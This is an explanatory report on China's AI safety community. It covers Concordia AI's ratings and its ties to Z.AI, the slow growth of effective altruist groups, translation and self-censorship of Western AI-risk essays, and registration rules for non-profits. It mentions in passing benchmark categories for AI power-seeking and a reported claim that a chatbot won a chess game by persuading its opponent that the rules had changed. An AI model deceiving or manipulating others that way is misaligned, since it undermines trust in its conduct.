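For safeguards in Chinese models, the closest comparison is the state-affiliated think tank's test of coding models, which also found weak protection against cyber misuse. According to Concordia AI, the think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, whereas Concordia gives it the same priority as weapons and cyberattacks. Both are competent evaluators in Beijing, but deciding what to measure is partly a judgement about which risks to worry about.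 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also runs its own assessments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invites companies to register, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can presumably stay away.

A rating can also look at how a company behaves. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had reviewers judge companies' policies and disclosures for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). They noted that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had begun to share more about how it assesses risk, but found that outside reviews of AI companies in general were "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the largest American developers, so Concordia's difficulties with independence are not unique to China.

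### Rating developers while working with them

Concordia's independence is most open to question in its work with Z.AI. The framework for open-weight models is a joint product, with five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI. It presents the release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 as a practical example of how to publish a powerful model responsibly. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then opened wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

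Other accounts of Z.AI are less flattering than the framework's. SemiAnalysis studied nine companies, including Z.AI, and found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.AI set up a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and later removed it from its website. Future findings will go through state databases. Colville attributes the change to government control over such disclosures. None of this contradicts the framework's description, because a company can test carefully and publish little.

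The framework's content is mixed evidence on whether it was written to suit its co-author, Z.AI. It calls for stricter thresholds and for tests with the safeguards stripped out, which would take an open-weight developer time and money, so it was probably not written only to please Z.AI. But three of its other positions, while defensible on their merits, do suit the company. It recommends "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor that affects risk, which leaves developers plenty of discretion. It asks for only light measures when a model is well below the frontier of closed models, and some Chinese releases would qualify, since Concordia's own comparisons put Chinese models behind the best American ones. It also sets aside loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

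A similar difficulty arises with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia's partner on the general risk framework. The laboratory builds models and co-writes roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia counts. The difficulty also arises with Concordia's unnamed consulting clients.

Concordia argues that the alternatives to its platform are worse, because developers' reports on their own models lack common standards and outside verification, and one-off third-party tests don't show change over time. These are good reasons to have such a platform. On conflicts of interest, Concordia describes itself as independent, and the framework's note about the two organisations doesn't mention whether money passed between them.

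The published results show no sign that Concordia favours Chinese companies. The safest model families at launch were American, and Tencent scored badly. Favouritism towards clients is a more likely problem. If Concordia scored a client more leniently than its domestic rival, outsiders would find that much harder to spot than national bias. The partnership with Z.AI is public, so readers can take it into account when comparing GLM's scores with DeepSeek's, but they can't do this for the consulting clients.

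## How did effective altruist, rationalist and student groups form in China, and why have they stayed small?

Brian Tse started an effective altruism group in Hong Kong in 2015, several years before he founded Concordia AI. He had learned of the movement on an exchange at Harvard, and he gathered six friends to run the group with him, according to EA Hong Kong's *History of EAHK*. A year later they held Asia's first EAGx, one of the movement's regional conferences. Effective altruism groups on the mainland have remained small and hard to find because their organisers deliberately held back, universities control what students can organise, and very few people could make a living from the subject. Chinese research on AI safety has meanwhile grown fast, mostly without these groups.

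### First meetings in Hong Kong and Shanghai

Readers of LessWrong, the rationalist forum, were the first of these groups to meet. An invitation to a Hong Kong meetup went out on 2 March 2011, according to a list attached to the forum post *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*. In a comment on another post, *Shanghai Less Wrong Meetup April 30th 2pm*, the organiser said he had brought three people together and they had talked about OpenCog, a project to build general AI. That post announced what he believed was the second LessWrong meetup in Asia, at a Starbucks in Shanghai. Shanghai still had few readers in 2013, when the organiser of a *Shanghai Meetup* promised a short talk on cognitive biases, followed by board games, and expected two other people.

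These notices are in English, and many of the people who answered them were probably foreigners. In the thread for the *Hong Kong LW meetup*, one reader asked whether the forum had any members native to the city or only "transplanted westerners". In Beijing, the public record seems to begin later, with Tse's return from Britain and the founding of Concordia.

Effective Altruism Hong Kong developed furthest. According to an audio version of a survey of Asian groups, which The Nonlinear Library published some time after July 2023, it had five core organisers, two of them with grants to work part-time. About 200 people had joined its Slack workspace, and between eight and 20 came to its fortnightly socials. Since 2020, 107 people had taken its introductory course, the Horizon Fellowship. The group registered as a limited company in July 2023, as a step towards becoming a charity. It still publicly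 advertises talks, careers events and research on local charities, and EA HKU has a listing at the University of Hong Kong. The organisers of an *EA Summit* on 7 March 2026 invited newcomers to discuss subjects that included AI safety.

The Hong Kong group's experience doesn't show what a mainland group could do, because Hong Kong has its own courts, company law and universities. Even so, the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 has restricted political life there too. The group has always included local people, expatriates and mainlanders who had moved to the city, and for most of its history local people were a small minority. A mainland student in Hong Kong could therefore openly join a kind of group that would have been hard to find at home.

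### Why the movement chose to go slowly

Effective altruism's leaders discussed China early and decided not to rush. Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018) gives the fullest account of their reasons. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good. He had lived in China for almost a year, attended a retreat in Hong Kong on the movement's prospects there, and overseen funding for someone to work full-time on helping Western organisations understand the country.

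His main worry was what he called "lock in". Articles and websites stay online for years, so the impression they give the public of a movement is hard to change. For example, 80,000 Hours had once promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, and people still thought this was its main message, however often its staff denied it. In China, a bad start could also bring censorship, which is even harder to undo.

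Effective altruists in the West usually introduced their ideas through charities that work in Africa. This was harder in China, where donors seldom give abroad and the law barred foreign non-profits from raising money. The careers advice would also have needed to change. One reader pointed out that earning to give makes less sense where salaries are lower, while working directly on a problem may be just as valuable.

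The first Chinese name for effective altruism also posed a political risk. It was a literal translation that sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which Todd expected the government to dislike. If the movement had grown quickly under that name, it would have attracted attention before its members had worked out how to explain it.

Todd proposed starting with a few people who knew both China and the movement well, and reaching them through conversation. He reasoned that a committed member might put in ten times the effort of a casual one and use it ten times as effectively, and so achieve a hundred times as much. Once there were about 100 such people, they could write their own material, test it on each other, and only later publish it. He wanted a local movement that drew on effective altruism without simply copying it.

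*Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a later post on the movement's forum, reported that the number of people with careers in this area had grown since 2018, enough to help translate two books on catastrophic risk into Chinese. Even so, it too favoured avoiding broad publicity.

### The case against caution

Todd's critics made good points. One replied that most of his reasons counted against mass publicity and hardly applied to translation. Organisers of small groups wanted a few texts in their own language to read together, and it was unclear how a group could reach 100 committed members without any. Another reader thought that early recruits might be worth more than later ones because they have longer to recruit others. If so, recruiting early could justify some damage to the movement's image.

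An organiser from the Czech Republic, where a national group had just started, argued that volunteers who are told to wait lose interest, or leave the field to someone less careful. He also thought that people in London and Oxford underestimated the cost of building the personal connections they recommended. If he had relied on his academic salary alone, attending a conference in Oxford would have cost him more than a month's disposable income. But he accepted that China was an extreme case.

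Todd had treated private conversation as the safe alternative to publicity. A Chinese reader living in the West, who broadly agreed with Todd, cast doubt on this. The reader said that the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements, and described how police had treated missionary friends about ten years earlier. Police monitored their activities, especially when local people took part, limited them to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed the missionaries. This evidence is second-hand, and the authorities probably treat foreign religion more strictly than a reading group on ethics. But it suggests that a quiet network of personal contacts can look more suspicious to the police than a public lecture.

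First impressions of effective altruism do lock in, and groups can fail to correct them even without censorship. An organiser with experience of Germany and Switzerland reported that people there still thought the movement was about donating to a short list of charities, and that journalists kept quoting the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide.

Nobody tried fast, open growth on the mainland, so it can't be compared directly with the cautious approach. Hong Kong offers the closest comparison. Its organisers did much of what Todd advised against in China, including holding a conference within a year of starting, and after about eight years they had around 200 people online and a couple of dozen at most at in-person events. Beijing and Shanghai together have about six times Hong Kong's population, so at the same rate they would have had more than 1,000 people online. Hong Kong's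 better English and freer campuses explain part of the mainland's shortfall, and caution presumably explains some of the rest.

The cautious strategy also made it harder for people to join. In February 2023 a user of the movement's forum, having found no active groups in mainland China, asked for a list of them in *Question about contacting EAs in China*. One person recommended going through personal connections and named the best person to ask, but the name has since been removed "for privacy reasons". Another user wrote, perhaps with some irony, that Todd's essay had held up most translation work for many years. A few months later a student in Shanghai, who had followed effective altruism for two years and could not find a group to join, tried to start one by posting *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group*. Someone advised adding as many "Chinese characteristics" as possible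 and keeping the ideas separate from Western politics.

Todd later revised his view somewhat, writing that he had underplayed the importance of expanding into new languages. He wrote that the right course was to build a capable team of native speakers and then invest heavily in it, and he named the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example. In China the first half of this plan worked better than the second. The early network produced a few very effective people, including Tse, and nobody has reported a public backlash against the movement. Caution has probably served AI safety better than haste would have, because the subject could reach professors and officials without the movement's name. But it has left little of an effective altruist community for a student in Shanghai to find.

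### Lao Mein's essay and its critics

The best-known first-hand account of this community is hostile to it. In April 2023, a Chinese writer using the name Lao Mein posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong. China's internet regulator had just proposed rules for generative AI, and some Western readers hoped they were a sign that Beijing would consider a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought this hope was naive and reported that people in China were talking about how far Baidu's chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT.

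Lao Mein had also looked through the Chinese forums for effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety, and reported that most members were expatriates or people living outside China. Most posts were in English and repeated Western ideas. Lao Mein described Concordia as the only significant AI safety group and said it worked only on recruiting and training other people. Effective altruists had been trying to build a Chinese field for more than five years, but Lao Mein did not see one.

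The essay gave two main reasons. Few people could move between the Western movement and Chinese technical circles, and the movement's moral appeal did not work in China. According to the essay, people there look down on volunteering and regard a student who wants to change the world as childish. Lao Mein's co-workers found the idea of AI risk interesting and did not dispute it. They said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, then went back to what they were doing.

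Several readers objected to the essay. One complained that it cited almost no evidence. Another, a Chinese field-builder who had not lived in the country since 2015, said that many young Chinese shared the ideals Lao Mein dismissed, but agreed that the shortage of go-betweens was a serious problem. This reader mentioned a recent interview on AI safety in Sanlian Life Week, a Chinese magazine, which had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The interview led to only a few enquiries, however. A third reader said that about ten people had been doing this work for a few years, and that they badly needed more money and, above all, more people.

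When asked for links, Lao Mein also conceded that the forums were invitation-only and mostly used by expatriates, and that finding native Chinese discussion would take more digging. This weakens the essay considerably, because it judged Chinese interest in AI safety mainly from forums that few Chinese people could enter.

In the thread, Lao Mein described a small group called CSAGI as the only one in China doing technical work on alignment, and said its founder was paying for everything himself because he could not navigate Western non-profit funding. A member of the group replied that they were working on the "ontological crisis" problem. An AI may learn its goals in terms of one picture of the world and later adopt a better picture in which those terms no longer refer to anything, which makes it unclear what the AI will try to do. CSAGI was using model theory, the branch of logic that studies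 how formal languages relate to the things they describe. The member said the work was slow because they lacked money and had few people. Lao Mein answered that effective altruists in China had said they would be interested in funding the group, and asked whether CSAGI had approached them.

Lao Mein guessed that each side had assumed the other would get in touch if money was needed. If so, discretion made funding harder to arrange here too. CSAGI's website had been offline for some time, the possible funders were on private forums, and a pseudonymous stranger had to tell one side about the other in public. It is unclear whether CSAGI ever applied for funding or finished its work.

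### What has changed since 2023

The essay's description of research went out of date quickly, and parts of it were probably wrong when it appeared. Concordia's first survey, six months later, listed 13 key research groups. Lao Mein may have been using a narrower definition, since much of what Concordia counts, such as work on making models resist attack, is fairly different from CSAGI's kind of problem. But the number of papers has since risen enough that one can no longer say there is no field.

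Lao Mein's explanation for the slow start has held up better. The growth came from professors and their students, whom universities already paid, and effective altruist ideals seem to have had little to do with it.

The newest group is also at a university. Tsinghua University listed the launch of 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly the "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub", on its news page on 21 July 2026. Nathan Labenz, who attended the launch, said on The Cognitive Revolution that the hub has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help lead it. The hub will invite researchers from abroad to work in Beijing for a time and pay for its own students to visit similar hubs elsewhere. Speakers had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. Chinese researchers presented papers at the launch and put the logos of Western safety organisations, such as Apollo Research and METR, on their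 slides as inspiration.

Labenz did not name the board members or the donors. The organisers told him that the money came from neither the government nor the university. He guessed that it was philanthropic, but said he did not fully understand the arrangement. If he is right, this is mainland China's closest equivalent to the philanthropy that built the American field. The hub is not independent, because it belongs to a state university, but the university gives it protection that the earlier circles lacked. Its plans resemble what effective altruists had wanted for China since about 2018, which was a small, well-connected, funded team with Chinese roots.

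### What a reading group needs on a Chinese campus

Mainland universities supervise student clubs closely. Under national rules, students who want to found a club apply to the university with a minimum number of founding members, a written constitution and a staff adviser. The university's party committee makes the final decision. Its Youth League committee, which belongs to the Communist Party's youth organisation, usually handles registration, yearly reviews and everyday supervision. Clubs generally need approval for their events, and outside speakers need a further check. Inviting a foreigner normally also involves the university's international office. Each university writes its own version of these rules, and some enforce them more strictly than others.

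Suppose eight students want to spend a term reading papers on whether AI models deceive their testers. They can meet in a canteen, and probably nobody will mind. But they can't easily book a room, recruit at the autumn club fair or use the university's name. The group will probably end when its two keenest members graduate.

Student groups that register get a room and new members, but also an adviser who has to answer for them. AI safety is easy to defend to an adviser because Chinese leaders use the phrase themselves. Effective altruism needs much more explaining, since it comes from abroad and includes claims about how people should live. An adviser may also object to particular texts. If professors avoid *AI 2027* as too political, a lecturer without a permanent post is unlikely to put it on a student reading list. Even a video call with a researcher abroad may need several signatures.

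A third option is to persuade a professor to run the discussions as a research-group seminar. The club rules then hardly matter, the professor can invite foreign visitors through the usual academic channels, and the readings may lead to a paper. This is probably the most attractive choice for a student who wants a career in the subject. It also helps to explain why independent campus groups stay small, because their most committed members have good reason to join a laboratory. Tsinghua took the same route on a larger scale when it announced the hub's launch together with an "international academic symposium".

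Hong Kong's universities have their own rules, and their students do not need the Youth League's approval. International high schools on the mainland are another partial exception. A 2024 post listed on the EA Forum's *China* page discusses starting effective altruism clubs in them. Many pupils at these schools go on to university abroad, so a club there may recruit more people for groups overseas than for groups in China.

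### From first interest to a job

A student who becomes interested in AI risk today will most likely have met the idea in a lecture, an article on WeChat or a translated book. The first serious obstacle is finding other people. A student at Tsinghua or Peking University may share a building with researchers in the field, but at an ordinary university in an inland province there may be nobody else interested. No public list of groups exists, so the student has to find one through personal contacts. More people probably drop out at this stage than at any later one, though their departures go unnoticed.

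People who find others with the same interest can read together, take an online course, or apply for a fellowship such as those Concordia and Tianxia have run. Places on courses and fellowships are scarce. Even Hong Kong's course, which its organisers advertise openly, had taken only about 30 people a year by the time of the survey, and it covers effective altruism generally, with AI as one of several subjects.

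The next step is research, where opportunities have grown most since 2023. A good student can now look for a supervisor among the 20 or so university groups that Concordia lists, and the Tsinghua hub may also offer visits abroad. This step favours people with strong technical records. Equally committed students of law, philosophy or international relations have far fewer supervisors to choose from.

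After graduation, students can earn good salaries at AI companies, but they may end up working on content rules or on making models more capable. An academic career is possible but slow, and Concordia can hire only a few people. Some graduates go abroad and may not return, and others keep up their interest in their spare time. Nobody publishes figures on how many people take each route. A plausible guess is that the field loses most of its students early, when they can't find anyone to talk to, and most of its trained people later, when they can't find a job. More reading groups would help with the first problem but not the second.

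### A thin public record

The evidence for all this is limited. The Hong Kong group has published its own history and membership figures. For the mainland, the record consists mainly of old meetup notices, a few forum threads in English and the memories of people who usually write under pseudonyms. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*, a survey of Asian groups, describes the activities of the China Global Priorities Group, an effective altruist group that works on China, in general terms: holding discussions, identifying gaps in talent and developing programmes. The survey's contributors on Taiwan cited the Chinese government's "cautious stance" towards communities connected with effective altruism as a reason why Taiwan matters to the movement, so they had some interest in stressing it.

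Groups on the mainland have sensible reasons to keep quiet. A public list of members could embarrass a student who later applies for a government job, and a website that mentions foreign movements or foreign money invites questions. Concordia works in public, but its office, Chinese partners and seats on official committees protect it. A reading group of eight has no such protection and gains little from being known outside its campus.

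Some groups may also go unnoticed because they are small and short-lived, like student clubs anywhere. An outsider can't easily tell a discreet group from one that has stopped meeting, so there are probably more active groups on the mainland than the public record suggests, though it is hard to say how many more. Many of the people most likely to join work in university laboratories, where they don't need to call themselves a group.

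## How do ideas about AI risk cross between Chinese and English?

Few people in mainland China belong to an AI safety or effective altruist group, but Chinese articles about a single American essay on AI risk can draw more than a million views. Ideas pass between the two languages through translators, editors and newsletter writers, who each decide what to include. Chinese versions of Western arguments are mostly faithful, except on the subject of China's government. English readers can learn a lot about official Chinese documents and the views of scientists who worry about AI, but much less about what other Chinese people think.

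### Books and lectures in Chinese

Senior scientists helped bring the first books on AI risk to their colleagues in China. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, members of a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, published an article with co-authors on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They based their summary of possible solutions on *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They admitted that China had paid the subject relatively little attention and recommended studying the international discussion.

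Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*. In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at one of China's leading AI conferences.

These endorsements may have mattered more than the translation. Most Chinese researchers in the field could already read Russell in English, but a student who wanted to write a thesis on the subject could now tell a doubtful supervisor that Huang took it seriously.

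Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, spoke in Concordia AI's lecture series in about 2022. The papers Concordia translated for the series gave Chinese readers a short introduction to the field. This did not immediately change what researchers worked on. In early 2022, many Chinese safety researchers were still studying robustness and interpretability, and few were working on alignment.

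### What Chinese editors leave out

Online essays have probably reached more people than the books. Calvin Duff, a fellow at GovAI, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four of these essays for his AI Frontiers article *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). More than 20 were about *AI 2027*, and more than 20 were about *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of powerful AI, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Another 13 were about *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, some of them prompted a year later by his hedge fund's profits. Only six were about *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence.

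Duff found that 85 per cent of the 61 items took no position on the essay they described. He calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic, but that figure doesn't show this, because an account that has to post every day may summarise an American essay without caring whether it is right. Some individual items support him better. The WeChat account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", and a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car that had already gone off a cliff.

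The articles were much less complete on China. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese items mentioned it, and only 18 per cent of those on Amodei's essay did. The financial news service Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of that essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's version changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

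These cuts are short, but they change the argument. Amodei's warning was partly about the Chinese government, and the cuts left only a general warning about powerful people misusing AI. A reader of the Chinese version could admire him without learning that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China partly because he distrusts its government.

Editors probably made most of these cuts on their own initiative. Readers in China can access the English originals, and some Chinese writers discussed the passages about China, which would be surprising if officials had ordered everyone to remove them. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine items, also suggested self-censorship, although outsiders find it hard to tell whether a writer was being cautious or following an editor's rule.

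The business site 36Kr published a much shorter Chinese translation of Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk article on AI companions. In ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, Qian lists what was cut, including her argument that Beijing regulates AI boyfriends partly because it worries about the birth rate. The translation also changed "inside the Great Firewall" (the system that blocks foreign websites) to "inside the Great Wall". Qian thought some of the cuts were political and others were just for length, but in most translations an outsider couldn't tell which were which.

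### Three terms that change in translation

The Chinese for "alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), an ordinary word for lining things up, such as the edges of a text. It is a good translation, and like the English word, it does not specify whose wishes the machine should follow. Writers often add the word for "value". The *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from the industry ministry's think tank, lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of fast-improving models, in Jeffrey Ding's translation for ChinAI. A Western researcher will probably take this to mean systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. But Chinese rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so an official may think of a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer. A model could have either problem without the other.

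"Existential risk" loses part of its meaning in Chinese. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses the term for anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and permanent tyranny. The usual Chinese term, *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), means "survival risk". It is clearer than a translation using the word for "existence", which would remind readers of existentialist philosophy. But it makes the tyranny case hard to see, because everyone could survive under a tyranny. A Chinese editor would also be most likely to cut that case, so a sensitive subject drops out in translation without anyone having to censor it.

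Todd worried about the literal Chinese name for effective altruism, *youxiao lita zhuyi* (有效利他主义), which ends in *zhuyi*, the "-ism" of socialism and capitalism. Replacing *lita zhuyi* with *gongyi* (公益), the everyday word for charity and public-interest work, would make the name sound familiar and harmless to officials. But newcomers would expect a group that collects donations for schools or disaster relief, and they might never learn that the movement compares whole causes with one another.

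If a translator picks the official-sounding word, an editor can print the text, a professor can cite it in a grant application and a civil servant can repeat it in a meeting. This may be the only way for a small group without a powerful backer to be heard. But people can agree on the word without agreeing on the problem, especially when the word is as broad as *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

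CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark kept its name while its reported results narrowed. The first edition, in April 2024, included categories that Ding translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to Western worries about loss of control. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination (models stating false things with confidence), as Ding noted in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. A foreign reader who saw only the title could have assumed that CAICT was still publishing results on power-seeking.

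### What English readers get to see

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI for the free newsletter ChinAI. He often lets readers choose the next text. Issues such as *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarise the candidate articles and describe the outlets that published them. In one vote, readers overwhelmingly chose a CAICT report, though Ding had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI".

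The vote is an unusually open way of choosing, but it still favours policy documents, because that is what subscribers to a newsletter on Chinese AI tend to want. They get fewer articles about how Chinese people live with the technology. One of the pieces Ding considered but did not translate in 2025 was about a woman who spent two years building an AI version of her dead father. A reader of the chosen texts could easily conclude that Chinese discussion of AI consists mostly of official reports.

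Ding also uses notes to point out errors that a plain translation would repeat. The CAICT report says DeepSeek's chatbot beat ChatGPT at Chinese chess by persuading it that the rules had changed. Ding thought this was a mistake for a Western chess game that a chess channel had covered on YouTube. The mistake would have entered when the English story was retold in Chinese.

ChinaTalk mixes translation with reporting and opinion, and its writers tend to choose texts relevant to American policy. Concordia AI collects statements about AI risk by Chinese experts. These show that some Chinese scientists care about the subject, but not how common the concern is, because the collection would look the same however many other experts disagreed or had never thought about it.

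The audience for a scientist's statement also matters. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein claimed that Chinese scientists know which words their Western colleagues like to hear, and that China punishes "weird ideas" more harshly than America does. If he is right, some of the statements in such a collection may have been worded to please Western listeners. Huang and Gao addressed their 2021 article to Chinese colleagues, so it is better evidence of what they think than a friendly remark at a conference abroad would be.

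ChinAI, ChinaTalk and Concordia reach the same small readership. In 2023 the China Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China, which led to a reading list for people who mostly can't read Chinese. The list relies heavily on these three sources, so a newcomer will probably miss anything that none of them covers.

### Where the Chinese discussion happens

WeChat, the messaging app most Chinese people use every day, hosts "official accounts", which work like newsletters. AI Era and Synced, the two that produced the best coverage in Duff's sample, each have millions of followers. Comments under the articles are often restricted, so readers who want to debate them go elsewhere. Threads on Zhihu about *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views by May 2026, and those about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000. Professors, investors and anonymous employees share comments and rumours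 on Xiaohongshu, a photo-sharing app known abroad as RedNote. Users of Bilibili, a video site, made their own explanations of *AI 2027*.

Some people follow the English-language discussion without a translator. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer, identified only as H, who reads posts on X in the morning, argues on LessWrong and then drives to work at a Chinese company. People like H can read what the Chinese summaries leave out, but they have good reason not to repeat all of it on WeChat.

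None of these platforms forbids discussion of AI risk. Forbidden subjects include the Tiananmen massacre and Xi Jinping's private life and wealth, according to an interview published by Lawfare. But filters work on words, so a harmless conversation can trigger them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a man joked to a colleague on WeChat about Xi's reference to "immortality". The message stayed visible on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Since nobody tells users exactly where the limits are, careful writers keep well away from them. An outsider reading a thread can't tell whether a missing opinion was deleted, held back or never held by anyone, so agreement on a Chinese platform is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement on an open forum.

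### Liu Shengyu's essay

In mid-September 2026, days after Amodei had called for the leading companies to slow down, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) published a personal essay on WeChat. Its title translates roughly as "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday", and he told a commenter that he had written it without AI. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a model's calculations run fast on a chip, and had just delivered a central one for DeepSeek's V4.1. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year, and compared himself to a well-known knitter who has to start using a machine.

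Liu said he kept working because other companies' models would replace him even if he stopped or sabotaged his own. He thought society might end up either with shared abundance, which he called communism, or like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few corporations own nearly everything. He cut short his description of communism, saying "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise", in Irene Zhang's translation in ChinaTalk. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share the best AI cheaply. He compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted that he was exaggerating somewhat.

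The essay passed 100,000 views within two days, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"*. Liu added in a note the next day that the views were his own, not his company's, and that he had mainly wanted to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand.

Readers abroad learned different things about the essay depending on the outlet. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026), published in English by a state-owned Chinese media group, covered Liu's job and left out Anthropic. *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*, from India's NDTV, led with the Hitler comparison and did not mention the kernels. Neither report was false, but the first would have made Liu seem a wistful programmer and the second an angry nationalist. His stated objection was to private companies that keep powerful technology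 to themselves.

In *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), carried by NetEase, the nationalist site Guancha asked whether the essay was a counter-attack on Anthropic and quoted a comment that Chinese models had begun to hit back through an engineer instead of a press office. *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a DoNews column, turned Liu's remarks about competition into a rebuttal of Amodei, arguing that a slowdown protects the leader and is suicide for those behind. The official press took a similar line, treating calls for a slowdown as attempts to contain China, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026).

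Zhang found the replies on Zhihu, Xiaohongshu and Liu's own page overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human". This is much harsher than "gentle and elegant", but the two findings aren't directly comparable, because Duff counted articles that mostly summarised an essay, while Zhang read comments from people who had just enjoyed an attack on its author. Opinion has probably hardened, since Anthropic also publicly accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers in the meantime, but nobody has measured by how much.

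Liu accepts much of the Western safety argument. He expects AI to keep improving quickly, including by improving itself, and like many Western safety researchers, he explains the danger as a race that no participant can safely leave. Like Amodei, he fears that a small group will use AI to dominate everyone else, but they disagree about which group to fear and whether publishing powerful models makes the world safer. Liu writes little about AI escaping human control, so his essay is poor evidence of how Chinese engineers see that risk.

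Zhang thinks the hostility arises because Chinese readers underestimate how sincere the Americans are. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance who had spent years around AI that Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead because he believes in democracy. He asked whether that was really the only reason. The softened translations may have contributed to this suspicion, because readers who know Amodei only through versions that omit his opinions on China will naturally look for a hidden motive when his policies reflect those opinions. Full translations would remove that surprise, though some readers would probably like him even less.

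## Under what legal form can an AI safety group exist in China?

An AI safety group in China needs a legal identity to hire staff, rent an office or open a bank account. Private founders can register a company, or they can register a non-profit as an association, a social service organisation or a foundation. They can also run a programme inside a university or another existing body, or operate without registering. For a few people who want to study AI policy independently, a company is probably the only realistic choice, because most non-profits need a government sponsor and officials have little reason to sponsor one that does this work.

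Private founders cannot set up a "public institution", the form most state schools and research institutes take. Under the rules in Xinhua's *受权发布丨事业单位登记管理条例* (2026), only state bodies, or organisations using state assets, can set one up.

### Three kinds of non-profit

Chinese law calls registered non-profits "social organisations". At the end of 2024 China had 872,119 of them, according to UDN's *陸民政部：社會團體禁設地域分支機構* (2026). Of these, 481,333 were social service organisations, 380,985 were associations and 9,801 were foundations.

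Under the State Council's *社會團體登記管理條例* (1998), an association is a membership body that Chinese citizens form voluntarily to pursue the members' shared aims. It may not run a business for profit. A local association needs at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations, and 30,000 yuan (about US$4,000) in funds. The authorities can reject an application if a similar association already exists in the area. The government revised these regulations in March 2026, but Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) describes changes mainly to mergers, debts and deregistration, so the registration requirements appear unchanged.

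A social service organisation uses its founders' private money to provide a service and has no members. Examples include private schools, care homes and small research institutes. The national rules, also from 1998, require suitable staff, premises and funds but set no minimum sum. On paper, this form is the best fit for a small AI safety group.

Foundations use donated money for a public purpose. The State Council revised the Foundation Regulations in October 2026, effective 1 January 2027, and raised the cash requirement for national foundations. According to Xinhua's *受权发布丨基金会管理条例* (2026), a foundation needs 2 million yuan in cash if it registers with a city, 4 million with a province and 20 million with the ministry. Beijing ranks as a province, so a foundation there would need 4 million. A foundation must also have full-time staff and a fixed address, and its founders may not appeal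 to the public for money while they are preparing the application.

### Two authorities, and either can refuse

Most social organisations are subject to dual control, under which the civil affairs authorities register each group and a supervisory unit (业务主管单位) sponsors it and is accountable for it. The supervisory unit is either a government department in the group's field or an organisation the government has authorised for this role.

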